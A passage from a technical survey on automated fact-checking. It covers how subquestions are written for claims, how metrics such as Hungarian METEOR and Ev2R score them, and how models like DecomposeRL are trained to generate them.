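1. The first annotator extracts the claim, adds the context needed to understand it, and records details such as the speaker and date.
2. The second writes questions with the help of the fact-check, answers them from web sources and gives a provisional verdict.
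3. The third sees the claim, questions and answers but not the fact-check, and gives a verdict with a written justification.
4. If the two verdicts differ, two new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3. If theirs differ too, the researchers discard the claim.

The third step tests whether a list is comprehensive, which nobody did for ClaimDecomp. About 28% of the training claims went through the second round. That is a lot, given that the question writers had the fact-check open. Some of the mismatches, though, probably came from hard verdicts rather than missing questions.

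A reference answer is fair only if a checker could have found it when the claim appeared. Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not let annotators cite the fact-check itself, and gave them a search tool that showed only pages from before the claim's date. They also split the data by time. The training claims end in August 2020 and the test claims run from the end of October 2020 to December 2021, so no evidence attached to a training claim is newer than a test claim.

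Some later evidence still got in. When annotators could not date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later, and Google sometimes misdates pages. About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on AVeriTeC, which had a more serious leak. The documents that the organisers supplied for some claims included human fact-checks of those claims. The organisers have since released a corrected set.

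All these safeguards apply to the answers. The annotators still wrote their questions with the fact-check in front of them.

### What yes/no questions gain and lose

To write a yes/no question, an annotator has to decide what the evidence must show. Two AVeriTeC annotators worked on a claim that involved comparing alcohol consumption in South Africa with that in other countries. One asked where South Africa ranked and found that it was ninth of 53 African countries in 2016. The other asked for the average consumption per person and found 7.1 litres. Schlichtkrull and colleagues accept both as possible ways to make the comparison. A yes/no question such as "Do South Africans drink more than people in most African countries?" would have shown that the second annotator also needed figures for other countries, since the ranking answers it but the average alone does not.

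Yes/no answers are also easy to compare and count, while two paragraphs on the same subject may agree only in part. But a "yes" doesn't give the size of an effect. "Did unemployment fall?" gets the same answer whether it fell by 5% or 0.1%. A yes/no question can also hide an ambiguity that an open question would reveal. For example, Biden's figure of a 15% fall in violent crime is right for the rate but not for the number of crimes, and someone who asked how much crime fell would probably find both figures.

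Another weakness is that a writer can turn almost any claim into a yes/no question by adding a question mark, without breaking it down. Chen and colleagues therefore used a scoring rule under which a generated question that repeats the whole claim gets credit for only one reference question, however many it covers.

A list can also mix open and yes/no questions. For the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions, the AVeriTeC list has two open questions that establish the size of the fall, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017. The third is a yes/no question about a possible objection, whether emissions rose after 2017. They rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, and the verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

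### Scoring a list by hand

Chen and colleagues score a generated list by its recall, the share of reference questions that it covers:

recall = (reference questions matched by a generated question) / (all reference questions).

A generator that found both literal questions about Biden's crime figures but neither implied one would have a recall of 2/4, or 0.5. Chen and colleagues gave the generator the number of questions to write, which they set to the length of the reference list.

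Deciding whether two questions match takes judgement. Chen and colleagues treat asking whether in-person voting is safer than postal voting as equivalent to asking whether mail-in ballots carry a greater risk of fraud, although the two questions share few words. One of the researchers judged all 146 reference questions for 50 claims, so we don't know how far a second judge would have agreed.

Automatic measures of text similarity would take less work, but they miss small changes that matter. One question in the collection is "Are all students in Georgia required to attend chronically failing schools?" Without the word "all", the answer could change from "no" to "yes". ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gives the two versions 0.95. All ten words of the shorter version appear in the same order in the eleven-word original, so precision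 is 10/10, recall is 10/11 and F1 is 20/21. BERTScore, which compares words by their numerical representations in a language model, gives 0.99.

Chen and colleagues also tried these measures on whole lists, using the best possible pairing of generated and reference questions. For two generators that were given only the claim, the correlation with recall judged by hand ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, depending on the measure and the generator. BERTScore was especially uninformative, averaging between 0.91 and 0.93 for four generators whose recall, judged by hand, ranged from 0.43 to 0.81.

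### The AVeriTeC score

Schlichtkrull and colleagues nevertheless needed an automatic score for AVeriTeC, and they based it on METEOR. This measure comes from machine translation and counts the words that two texts share, including words with the same stem and synonyms. Let *Y* be the reference list, *Ŷ* the generated list and *f*(*ŷ*, *y*) the METEOR similarity of two items. The score for the list is

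*u*(*Ŷ*, *Y*) = (1/|*Y*|) max Σ *f*(*ŷ*, *y*) *X*(*ŷ*, *y*),

where *X*(*ŷ*, *y*) is 1 if the pairing joins *ŷ* to *y* and 0 if it does not. The maximum is over all pairings in which each item has at most one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing, so the measure's name is Hungarian METEOR.

The items can be questions alone or questions with their answers. For the overall AVeriTeC score, a system gets credit for a correct verdict only if its questions and answers reach *u* ≥ 0.25. Suppose a reference list has three items and a system submits two, with similarities of 0.40 and 0.30 to their partners. The third reference item has no partner and adds nothing, so *u* = 0.70/3, or about 0.23, and a correct verdict gets no credit. Even a useless third item with a similarity of 0.05 would raise *u* to 0.25, and a correct verdict would then get credit.

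The cut-off is hard to meet even for people. When a second set of annotators redid 100 claims, their questions scored 0.28 against the first set, but their questions with answers scored only 0.22, which is below the cut-off. Often the two annotators had reached the same verdict from different sources or phrased equivalent questions differently. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' baseline system scored 0.21, almost the same as the human annotators, but its low scores came much more often from wrong evidence, which the measure does not distinguish from differences in sources or phrasing.

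The 2024 competition gave stronger reason to doubt the Hungarian METEOR score. Participants rated 278 samples of evidence retrieved by the systems. The score's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.005 for coverage of the reference evidence and 0.008 for relevance to the claim. One sample gave numbers that contradicted the reference evidence but scored high because the wording was similar. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also found that adding two copies of each question raised the baseline's evidence score by 2 points.

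### Ev2R, the replacement

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, proposed having a language model compare facts instead of words. The model splits the retrieved evidence *Ê* and the reference evidence *E* into single facts, and decides for each fact whether the other text supports it. Precision is the share of facts in *Ê* that *E* supports, and recall is the share of facts in *E* that *Ê* supports. The full measure also includes a trained classifier, which reads the claim and the retrieved evidence and gives a probability for the correct verdict:

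Ev2R = ½ F1 + ½ *p*(correct verdict | claim, *Ê*).

The second term gives credit to evidence that differs from the reference but still leads to the right verdict.

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the next competition, which replaced Hungarian METEOR with the recall part of Ev2R, using a cut-off of 0.5. The organisers left out precision so that systems would not lose credit for useful background. They also left out the classifier, so a system that takes a different but valid route to the verdict can still fail. In their human ratings, 79% of the retrieved evidence was mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% covered little or none of the reference evidence.

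The new score agrees with human ratings much better than the old one did, with a correlation of about 0.41 for coverage and about 0.24 for relevance. These correlations are still modest, since 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the coverage ratings. The change also reordered the systems, as shown by a leaderboard reprinted in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025).

| System | Old score (METEOR) | New score (Ev2R recall) |
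|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| yellow flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The baseline ranks first on the old score and ties for last on the new one. Ullrich and Drchal's system won, up from third place the year before. They attribute part of that rise to the new scoring and call for a study of which behaviours it rewards.

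The new score has weaknesses too. In Akhtar and colleagues' tests, adding redundant sentences lowered METEOR by 26% and hardly affected Ev2R recall, but replacing words with synonyms lowered Ev2R recall by 11%, slightly more than it lowered METEOR. How the evidence is presented also seems to affect recall. In *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) kept the number of retrieved documents at ten and changed only how they processed the text. Recall was 0.52 with the documents themselves, 0.49 with summaries, and 0.56 after a model had rewritten the summaries as answers to questions.

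A system can also match more of the reference questions without finding more of the reference evidence. When the 2025 organisers replaced the winning system's language model with GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, its score for questions alone rose from 0.20 to 0.50, but its score for questions with answers fell from 0.48 to 0.44, and its overall score also fell. The organisers had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this result is preliminary, but it is a reason not to judge a question generator only by how well its questions match a reference list.

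Some researchers still use the old score. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward based partly on METEOR similarity to the reference questions, and evaluated them with the 0.25 cut-off. Their models' questions score about 0.46, compared with 0.28 when one human annotator's questions are scored against another's. The models learned to imitate the wording of the references and could submit up to five questions per claim, whereas the annotators wrote 2.6 on average, so the higher score doesn't show that the models ask better questions than people.

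Both versions of the AVeriTeC score also depend on the accuracy of the verdicts, and most of the claims are false. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a sample of 100 claims, and always answering "refuted" would be right for 66% of them. Only 1.7% of the 2025 test claims have the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", so a system could mislabel every claim that is accurate but misleading with very little effect on its score.

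### Hindsight and needless questions

Chen and colleagues warned annotators against questions that only someone who had done the research would ask, but the collection includes some. In October 2018 the singer Taylor Swift wrote that the politician Marsha Blackburn had voted against renewing the Violence Against Women Act. The reference list for this claim includes "Did Blackburn vote for an alternative version of this reauthorization?" The question is good because the answer could change what a reader makes of the vote. Someone who knows Congress well might think of it, but most people would learn of the alternative only by looking up the voting record. A generator given only the claim still loses credit for omitting the question.

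The effect is probably large. When Chen and colleagues let a model read the justification paragraph, its recall of implied questions rose from 18% to 50%. QABriefs has the same problem. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many of its questions mention people or events that appear only in the fact-check. Low recall on implied questions can therefore mean that a model failed to think of something a well-informed person would ask, or only that it did not know in advance what the fact-check had found. Researchers could distinguish the two by having people write a list of questions from the claim alone before they read the fact-check. None of the three collections includes such lists.

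Reference lists also omit questions that a checker might want. For Biden's claim, one of Chen and colleagues' models generated "Is Trump responsible for the increased murder rate?", which is close to the missing question about how much presidents influence crime. For the claim that Wisconsin had no significant rise in coronavirus cases from holding an election, a model generated a question about whether other states had one. Chen and colleagues consider both questions reasonable, but neither counts towards recall.

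Recall has no separate penalty for needless questions. At a fixed length, a needless question takes a place that a better one could have filled, but it lowers recall no more than a useful question that the annotators happened to omit. Recall also doesn't measure whether the generator would produce the right number of questions on its own, because it is given that number in advance, which nobody can do for a new claim. The AVeriTeC scoring is even more lenient because it allows ten questions per claim, while the reference lists average fewer than three.

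Even the reference lists contain unrelated questions. One of the researchers removed them from the ClaimDecomp lists for 50 claims, cutting an average of 0.3 questions per claim, or roughly one in ten. A generator that reproduced the original lists perfectly would have full recall but would still lead a checker to look for irrelevant evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest judging generated questions by how well they work in a later task, such as finding evidence.

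## Generating the questions with a model

Someone checking a new claim has no reference list and no finished fact-check, so a model drafting the questions must work from little more than the claim. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tested how well this works with T5-3B, a language model that is small and old by current standards. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the 800 training claims of ClaimDecomp.

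They tried two methods. In the first, the model receives the claim and the number of questions to write, and it writes the whole list in one go. A language model writes from left to right, so each question depends on the ones before it:

P(*q*₁, …, *q*_N | *c*, *o*) = P(*q*₁ | *c*, *o*) × P(*q*₂ | *q*₁, *c*, *o*) × … × P(*q*_N | *q*₁, …, *q*_{N−1}, *c*, *o*).

In the first method, the model can therefore learn not to ask the same thing twice. In the second, the model learns to write a single question, P(*q* | *c*, *o*), and Chen and colleagues sampled from it independently until they had enough questions. They removed exact duplicates, but many of the remaining questions were slight rewordings of each other.

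They also trained a version of each generator that could read the justification paragraph. The table gives each generator's recall on the 146 reference questions.

| Method | Input | All | Literal | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Claim | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| One question at a time | Claim | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Whole list | Claim and justification | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| One question at a time | Claim and justification | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

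From the claim alone, the better method recovered about three quarters of the literal questions but only about 18% of the implied ones. The second figure is rough because it comes from few questions. If about 30% of the 146 questions were implied, as in the larger sample that Chen and colleagues classified, the method recovered about eight of 44, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 32%. Even 32% is far below the rate for literal questions.

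### Why it helps to have evidence first

Most of the implied questions the model recovered required domain knowledge, which a model can learn from its training text. Questions about context, such as whether Marsha Blackburn voted for an alternative bill, more often depend on facts a model would have to look up. Chen and colleagues expect evidence to help most with these questions.

The rise from 0.18 to 0.50 supports this, but it overstates what a real search would achieve. The paragraph contained the hindsight built into the reference lists, and a page from an ordinary web search would seldom point so directly to the right questions. Even with the paragraph, the model missed half of the implied questions. The one-at-a-time method gained much less from it, probably because repeats used up its limited number of questions.

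Since writing questions and searching for evidence depend on each other, Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a search on the claim itself, perhaps focused on its background and the speaker. In this system, which they did not build, the model would write its questions from the passages the search found, and a human fact-checker would add whatever was missing.

Ullrich and Drchal's 2025 competition system uses part of the idea. It retrieves sources first, then gives them to a language model and asks it to write up to ten questions, answer them, and rate the possible verdicts, all in one response. The questions can therefore draw on facts that the claim doesn't mention. But they come too late to guide the search, so if the first search misses the alternative bill, the questions probably won't cover it either.

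### Prompting a larger model

For their 2023 system, Chen and colleagues replaced T5 with text-davinci-003, a large OpenAI model, without training it further. Their prompt contains four claims, each with the questions annotators wrote for it, followed by the new claim. They sampled from the model until they had ten different questions. In a pilot study, they found these questions more diverse and comprehensive than T5's, but they give no recall figures.

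Sampling more often makes a rare question more likely to appear. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing a particular implied question on each draw. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, in three draws and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, in ten. But sampling more often also makes the list longer and adds useless questions.

In one example, a speaker claimed that emergency-room visits for salmonella and similar illnesses spiked when San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. The model's first two questions were whether the city banned the bags and whether emergency visits rose. Its tenth was whether the ban directly caused the rise. The speaker implied this without stating it, so a list of only the first two questions would have left the implied part of the claim unchecked.

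The list for the claim about gun deaths in the United States is less tidy. It starts well, with "Is the United States the country with the highest rate of gun deaths?", the implied question that the annotators thought of. Another question is whether gun deaths make up a large portion of all deaths in the country, which has no bearing on how it compares with others. The tenth is whether any "mitigating factors" affect the country's gun death rate. Almost any fact about guns would justify a "yes", but that answer would make the claim no more or less believable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are "overcomplete" and contain redundant questions.

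A prompt can also state the rules instead of showing examples. Chungkham and colleagues turned the ClaimDecomp criteria for a good list of subquestions into a prompt with five instructions. None of the five is to look for what the claim implies. The 2022 generators did worst at this, so a prompt should probably include such an instruction, for example to write out the conclusion a listener would draw.

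### Questions from spans, subclaims and programs

*Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking* (Ousidhoum, Yuan and Vlachos, 2022) describes a system that gets varied questions by asking about different parts of the claim, rather than by relying on sampling. The system splits the claim into grammatical phrases, adds the speaker and the date, and writes one question about each of these "focal points". For a report that Miss Universe Guyana 2017 had been arrested at Heathrow with cocaine, the focal point "Miss Universe Guyana 2017" leads to a question about who she is. The system then removes near-duplicates and ranks the remaining questions by how similar they are likely to be to a human-written one. The questions need not be yes/no.

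Three raters scored questions for 25 claims from 0 to 3 on how much the answers would help in judging the claim. Varifocal's questions averaged 2.33, compared with 1.72 for the human-written questions from QABriefs. However, the raters often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.26), and QABriefs includes many background questions that are easy to beat. Every focal point comes from the claim or its metadata, so the method is good at covering what the speaker stated, but nothing in it leads to a comparison or premise that the speaker left out.

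HiSS and ProgramFC, two methods from 2023, prompt a model with worked examples. Roy Dipta and colleagues describe HiSS as breaking a claim into a hierarchy of subclaims, and ProgramFC as writing a small executable program whose steps check parts of the claim. Both methods organise the checking, but how well they cover implied content still depends on what the model includes.

### What is known about newer models

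A non-exhaustive search found no measurement of the recall of implied questions for any model from 2025 or 2026. The closest results concern stated content. Roy Dipta and Ferraro had two 2025 reasoning models write questions for claims from Wikipedia, then had another model judge whether the questions covered each subclaim in a reference set. Questions from OpenAI's o4-mini covered about 89% of the subclaims, and those from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, covered about 87%. The models could see the evidence when they wrote the questions, and a subclaim counted as covered even if it took several questions together.

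In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked by hand how well a model had split 15 long answers into 410 claims. They found three claims missing and one that misstated the original. Splitting a text into its stated parts now seems largely solved, at least for fairly straightforward factual text, but neither study covers implied questions.

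Current models contain far more knowledge than T5-3B did, so they would very likely recover more implied questions. Repeating the 2022 test would not show how many more, because the claims date from 2012 to 2021 and PolitiFact's articles about them are probably in the models' training data. A fair test would need claims newer than the model and reference lists written without hindsight.

### How DecomposeRL writes questions

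Few-shot prompts and fine-tuning both teach a model to imitate human questions. DecomposeRL, which Roy Dipta and colleagues released in May 2026, instead rewards a model for questions that help it reach the right verdict. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. The model receives a claim and a document with evidence, and writes a trace

τ = (*t*₀, *q*₁, *a*₁, *t*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *t*ₙ, *v*).

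Here *t*₀ is the opening reasoning, in which the model lists the parts of the claim and any vague terms. Each *q* is a question, each *a* is an answer based only on the document, and in each later *t* the model works out what remains to be checked. The trace ends with a verdict *v*, either "supported" or "refuted". The prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" when the document lacks the information.

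One claim was that both the Tantalus monkey and the vervet monkey live in Ethiopia and West Africa, but the document covered only the Tantalus monkey. The model's first question was about the Tantalus monkey's native range, and it found a list of countries. Its second was about the vervet monkey, which it answered with "I don't know". Its third was whether Ethiopia was on the Tantalus monkey's list. The answer was no, which was enough to refute the claim. Only the third is a yes/no question, so DecomposeRL does not produce question lists in quite the sense Chen and colleagues intended. Its advantage is that the model can base each question on earlier answers.

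For each training claim, the model writes eight traces. A scoring program adds up seven rewards for each trace, and training makes the traces with above-average totals more likely. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acts as judge for some of the rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Share of the layout rules that the trace follows | Fixed rules |
| Verification | Whether the final verdict is right | Comparison with the true label |
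| Question count | How close the number of questions is to a target | Formula |
| Diversity | How similar each question is to the closest earlier one, as a penalty | Embedding model |
| Coverage | Whether the claim and answers alone lead to the right verdict | Judge |
| Necessity | What happens to that verdict when one answer is missing | Judge |
| Joint quality | Answerability × atomicity × correctness | Judge |

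The target question count for each claim is the length of the minimal question list that GPT-5-mini wrote when given the document. If the target is *n*\* and the model asks *n* questions, the reward is max(0, 1 − |*n*/*n*\* − 1|). With a target of three, the reward is 1 for three questions, 2/3 for four, and 0 for six or more.

### Scoring a question by leaving it out

The model learns from differences between the eight traces for a claim, so it could learn very little from the judge's relevance ratings, which were about 0.9 for almost every question.

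The necessity score instead measures each answer's effect on the verdict. The judge gives one verdict from the claim and all the answers, without the document, and a second with one answer left out.

| Verdict from all answers | Verdict without this answer | Score | Question is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 | Necessary |
| Right | Right | +1/2 | Redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Neutral |
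| Wrong | Right | −1 | Harmful |

Each trace gets the lowest score among its questions. If two questions are necessary (+1 each) and one is harmful (−1), the trace scores −1, although the average would be +1/3. This prevents good questions from offsetting a misleading one.

Suppose the claim is "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1899, is in Lyon." Both parts are false, since the tower opened in 1889 and is in Paris. The model generates the questions "Did the Eiffel Tower open in 1899?" and "Is the Eiffel Tower in Lyon?", and correctly answers "no" to both. The judge must choose "refuted" if an answer contradicts any part of the claim, so its verdict is "refuted". Either answer alone would lead to the same verdict, so both questions count as redundant and score 1/2. The trace therefore also scores 1/2.

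The result is different for the true claim that the tower opened in 1889 and is in Paris. The judge may choose "supported" only if the answers confirm every part of the claim, so leaving out either answer changes the verdict to "not enough information". Both questions therefore score 1, although they are no better than the questions about the false claim.

The false claim's lower maximum score does no harm by itself, because training compares traces for the same claim. But a trace with only the question about Lyon would get a necessity score of 1 instead of 1/2, so the necessity reward favours reaching a verdict with the fewest questions. A reader who wants to know everything wrong with the claim needs both questions. If the target was two questions, the shorter trace would lose half a point on the question count, which would cancel out the gain.

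### Answerable, atomic and correct

The joint quality reward scores the question and answer together:

*R*_joint = (1/*n*) Σ (answerability × atomicity × correctness).

Answerability is 1 if the document fully answers the question and 0 otherwise. Atomicity is the share of five checks the question passes: it must be an actual question, ask about one thing, avoid joining two subclaims with words such as "and", have a verifiable answer, and refer to something specific in the claim. Correctness is 1 if the answer agrees with the document and adds nothing to it, and 0 otherwise.

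Multiplying the factors keeps the model from making up for a failure on one with high scores on the others. Suppose a trace has three questions. The first is perfect, the second passes four of the five atomicity checks, and the third is well written but has a wrong answer. The products are 1, 0.8 and 0, which average to a reward of 0.6. Averaging the three factors instead of multiplying them would give the trace about 0.87, so the wrong answer would lower the reward much less.

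Roy Dipta and colleagues want to reward honest abstention, so they drop the correctness factor when the answer is "I don't know". But they keep the answerability factor, which is 0 whenever the document can't answer the question. As they describe the rule, an abstention earns this reward only if the judge thinks the document contains an answer, so the question about vervet monkeys would earn nothing, even though abstaining was right.

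This encourages the model to ask only questions that the document already answers, but implied questions often point to something that the evidence found so far doesn't cover. The check for specific references to the claim also slightly disadvantages a question such as "Do presidents have much influence on crime rates?" DecomposeRL never searches for evidence, so its results show how well it uses a document, not whether it can think of implied questions and investigate them on the open web.

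### Training data and results

The training claims come from 14 existing collections with a total of about 155,500 claims. Roy Dipta and colleagues removed claims with very short or very long evidence, claims that mostly repeated the wording of their evidence, and near-duplicates. They also used an existing fact-checking model, MiniCheck-7B, to measure difficulty, and kept only claims where its confidence in the correct label was between 0.3 and 0.8. From the remaining claims that needed at least two questions, they chose a varied set of 5,000 and added 464 with long documents.

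The final 5,464 claims are mostly about general knowledge, news and health. Only 40 come from ClaimDecomp, so political claims like those Chen and colleagues studied make up less than 1% of the training set.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted claims, so guessing scores 50%. Nine of the test sets are "in-domain", meaning the training data includes claims from the same or closely related collections. Of the other two, CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact, only CoverBench is clearly new to the model. Roy Dipta and colleagues call both "out-of-domain" and state that neither contributed to training, but their table of training sources lists 1,069 claims from LLM-AggreFact.

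| Method | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, verdict only | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning before the verdict | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| Decomposed Prompting, 7B | 81.9 | 65.8 |
| HiSS, 7B | 81.1 | 67.0 |
| ProgramFC, 7B | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| DecomposeRL, 7B | 86.3 | 69.8 |
| Decomposed Prompting, 32B | 86.5 | 71.8 |
| Self-Ask with GPT-4.1-mini | 86.8 | 73.8 |

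Decomposed Prompting and Self-Ask are general methods for splitting a problem into smaller questions. DecomposeRL beats every other 7B method on both averages and nearly matches larger models on familiar kinds of claims. But GPT-4.1-mini is a small commercial model from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how DecomposeRL performs against the strongest models of 2026.

All eight of the earlier splitting methods that Roy Dipta and colleagues ran on the 7B model did worse in-domain than asking the same model directly for a verdict, so splitting alone did not produce DecomposeRL's gain. It isn't certain that the questions did either. The Qwen baselines had no training on these collections, and Roy Dipta and colleagues did not train a model on the same 5,464 claims to give verdicts without questions, so part of the 2.6-point in-domain gain could come from practice on similar claims.

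Checking the ClaimDecomp test claims is much easier when the evidence is supplied and there are only two labels. Direct prompting then scores 94.9, and DecomposeRL scores 98.6. A model can evidently reach the right verdict on these claims without recovering all the implied questions the annotators wrote.

Roy Dipta and colleagues also removed five of the rewards one at a time. They kept the format and verification rewards throughout, because training collapsed without them.

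| Reward removed | Change in-domain | Change out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| Coverage | −0.1 | −3.9 |
| Diversity | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Joint quality | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Question count | −0.1 | −1.7 |

The rewards for question quality hardly matter in-domain, but they appear to help on new kinds of claims. The evidence is mainly from CoverBench, where removing the necessity reward cut the score from 62.5 to 53.9. The size of the benefit is uncertain because CoverBench results are unstable. In a separate experiment, the CoverBench score was 62.5 with labels for all training claims, 54.3 with labels for half, and 60.6 with labels for a tenth. Roy Dipta and colleagues attribute the dip to conflicting training signals, but could not afford the repeated runs that would rule out chance. Overall, labels mattered surprisingly little. With a tenth of them, and the majority verdict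 of the eight traces replacing the rest in the coverage reward, the model still scored 84.6 in-domain and 69.7 out-of-domain.

One of the published failures shows a problem that none of the seven rewards addresses directly. The claim was that three of the five highest-earning golfers on the 2001 PGA Tour were American, but the table of earnings listed four Americans. The model counted three, listed all five golfers in its next answer without correcting the count, and wrongly judged the claim "supported" with a confidence of 0.998. The questions were sensible, and a reader could find the error from the trace.

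### Training a model to write subclaims

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, February 2026) also rewards a model for helping a verifier, but the model writes subclaims instead of questions. The method is designed to check language models' long answers one sentence at a time. The model first decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, then rewrites it to make sense alone, identifies relations such as cause and time, and splits it into subclaims.

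A very large model, Llama-3.1-405B, produced about 13,700 examples for a model with eight billion parameters to imitate. The smaller model then trained on 2,300 labelled passages with a reward in three equal parts. One part is for correct format. Another is for quality, which a judge model scores with a checklist. The third depends on a separate verifier, which estimates the probability that the evidence supports each subclaim. If *p̄* is the geometric mean of these probabilities and *ℓ* is 1 for a supported passage and 0 for an unsupported one, this part of the reward is

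1 − (*p̄* − *ℓ*)².

For example, two subclaims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6. The reward is 0.84 if the passage is supported and 0.64 if it is not.

The trained model averaged a macro-F1 of 71.75 over six test settings. With only a prompt, the same model scored 69.17 and the 405B model scored 71.07, so training made up for a fiftyfold difference in size. Training on only the format and verifier rewards worked less well. On one set of long answers, it produced fewer and coarser subclaims, and macro-F1 was 64.94, down from 68.57 with the prompt alone. As with DecomposeRL, rewarding only the verdict seems to teach habits that don't carry over to new material.

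DecomposeRL reads the document while it writes its questions, whereas the model that Magomere and colleagues trained writes its subclaims first, and a search follows for each one. Their model is therefore closer to what a checker of new claims needs. But Magomere and colleagues require the original sentence to entail every subclaim, and their checklist penalises ungrounded additions. For Biden's claim about crime, the statement that his two figures cover equal periods would count as such an addition. The design deliberately excludes most implied questions, which makes sense for checking a chatbot's factual statements but not for finding out how a politician's accurate figures mislead.

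### How many questions to ask

Human-written lists in ClaimDecomp average 2.7 questions, and the minimal lists GPT-5-mini wrote for DecomposeRL average 2.63. Chen and colleagues' 2023 system used ten. The system in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) allows ten rounds of questions, but on several datasets it tended to stop well before the tenth.

There is little direct evidence on the best number. Magomere and colleagues compared their model with FActScore, an earlier method that prompts a model to list every atomic fact. On two sets of single sentences, FActScore produced about 11 subclaims per sentence and their model about 2.4. Their model's macro-F1 was about 7 to 8 points higher on both sets. This suggests that very long lists reduce performance, but the subclaims also differed in quality, which may explain some of the gap. Splitting too little didn't work either. A method that left most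 long answers whole, averaging 1.7 subclaims, found only 8% of the unsupported answers in one test set.

For a claim that may mislead by omission, a sensible compromise is to draft about ten questions and search with fewer. A longer draft is more likely to include rare implied questions. The checker can then remove duplicates and any question whose answer would not change the verdict, which will leave three to five for many claims. If the first evidence raises a new doubt, the checker can add a question, as DecomposeRL does between answers.

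### Signs of a bad list

Repetition is the easiest fault to notice, but software that removes repeated questions can remove the wrong ones. "Is the United States the country with the highest number of gun deaths?" and "Is the United States the country with the highest percentage of gun deaths?" differ by only one word. A filter based on similar wording could delete one of them, although a checker needs to examine precisely that difference. A safer test is whether the same evidence would always give both questions the same answer.

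A list has drifted when its questions are about the topic rather than the claim, like the one about mitigating factors in gun deaths. The judge in DecomposeRL rated such questions as relevant, so asking a model "Is this relevant?" is a poor test. It is better to ask the model what the verdict would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and to drop the question if the verdicts are the same. This test can still remove a useful question when the answer to another question is enough to refute the claim, as with the Eiffel Tower, so the model should consider each question without the answers to the others.

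Splitting a claim too finely produces questions whose answers nobody would dispute. Magomere and colleagues give the example of the subclaim "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". In their human ratings, FActScore's subclaims covered the original sentences well, but almost every set contained overlapping subclaims. Splitting a question to remove its hidden assumptions carries a similar risk. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro added this step to ordinary question writing, accuracy on 300 biomedical claims rose by about one point with each of three prompts. On Wikipedia claims, accuracy rose slightly with one prompt and fell by up to 1.8 points with the other two.

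Missing context matters most when each question goes to a search engine separately. "What about the Vervet monkey?" makes sense inside DecomposeRL's trace, but as a search query it could return irrelevant results. "Did the murder rate increase by 26% this year?" would bring up figures for the wrong year. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* extracted claims carefully, but a reader still could not understand 13 of the 410 on their own. Before searching, a checker should replace every pronoun with a name and every "this year" with a date, and add the place if the claim leaves it out.

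## Using the questions to find evidence

Once the subquestions are written, the checker has to find text that answers them. In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues tested whether subquestions help with this. Their software only had to pick out the relevant paragraphs from PolitiFact's own article on each claim, which is much easier than searching the web.

### Finding paragraphs in a fact-check

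The test used 50 claims, whose articles averaged about 12 paragraphs. Three linguistics students read the articles alongside the reference questions and marked each paragraph that supported or refuted one of the questions. Typically three or four paragraphs in an article did, and the rest only gave context.

To score the paragraphs, Chen and colleagues used an entailment model. Such models compare statements, so the researchers used GPT-3's rewording of each question as a statement. "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?", from the list for the claim about Nancy Pelosi, would become "The stock purchases were improper insider trading." If *p*ᵢ is a paragraph and *h*ⱼ a statement, the score for the pair is

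*s*ᵢⱼ = P(*h*ⱼ follows from *p*ᵢ),

and the paragraph's overall score is its highest score for any statement, maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ. A paragraph that scores 0.9 for one statement and 0.1 for two others therefore gets 0.9. An average would give it only 0.37, although a paragraph that settles one question is worth reading even if it has nothing on the others.

By itself, this step finds only paragraphs that support a statement. A paragraph explaining that the purchases were legal would score low, just like a paragraph on an unrelated subject. So GPT-3 also wrote the negation of each statement, and the software scored the paragraphs against the negations too. The software then merged the two sets of results and kept as many of the highest-scoring paragraphs as the students had marked.

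The table gives the F1 scores (in percent) of three entailment models, which differ in their training data, and of BM25.

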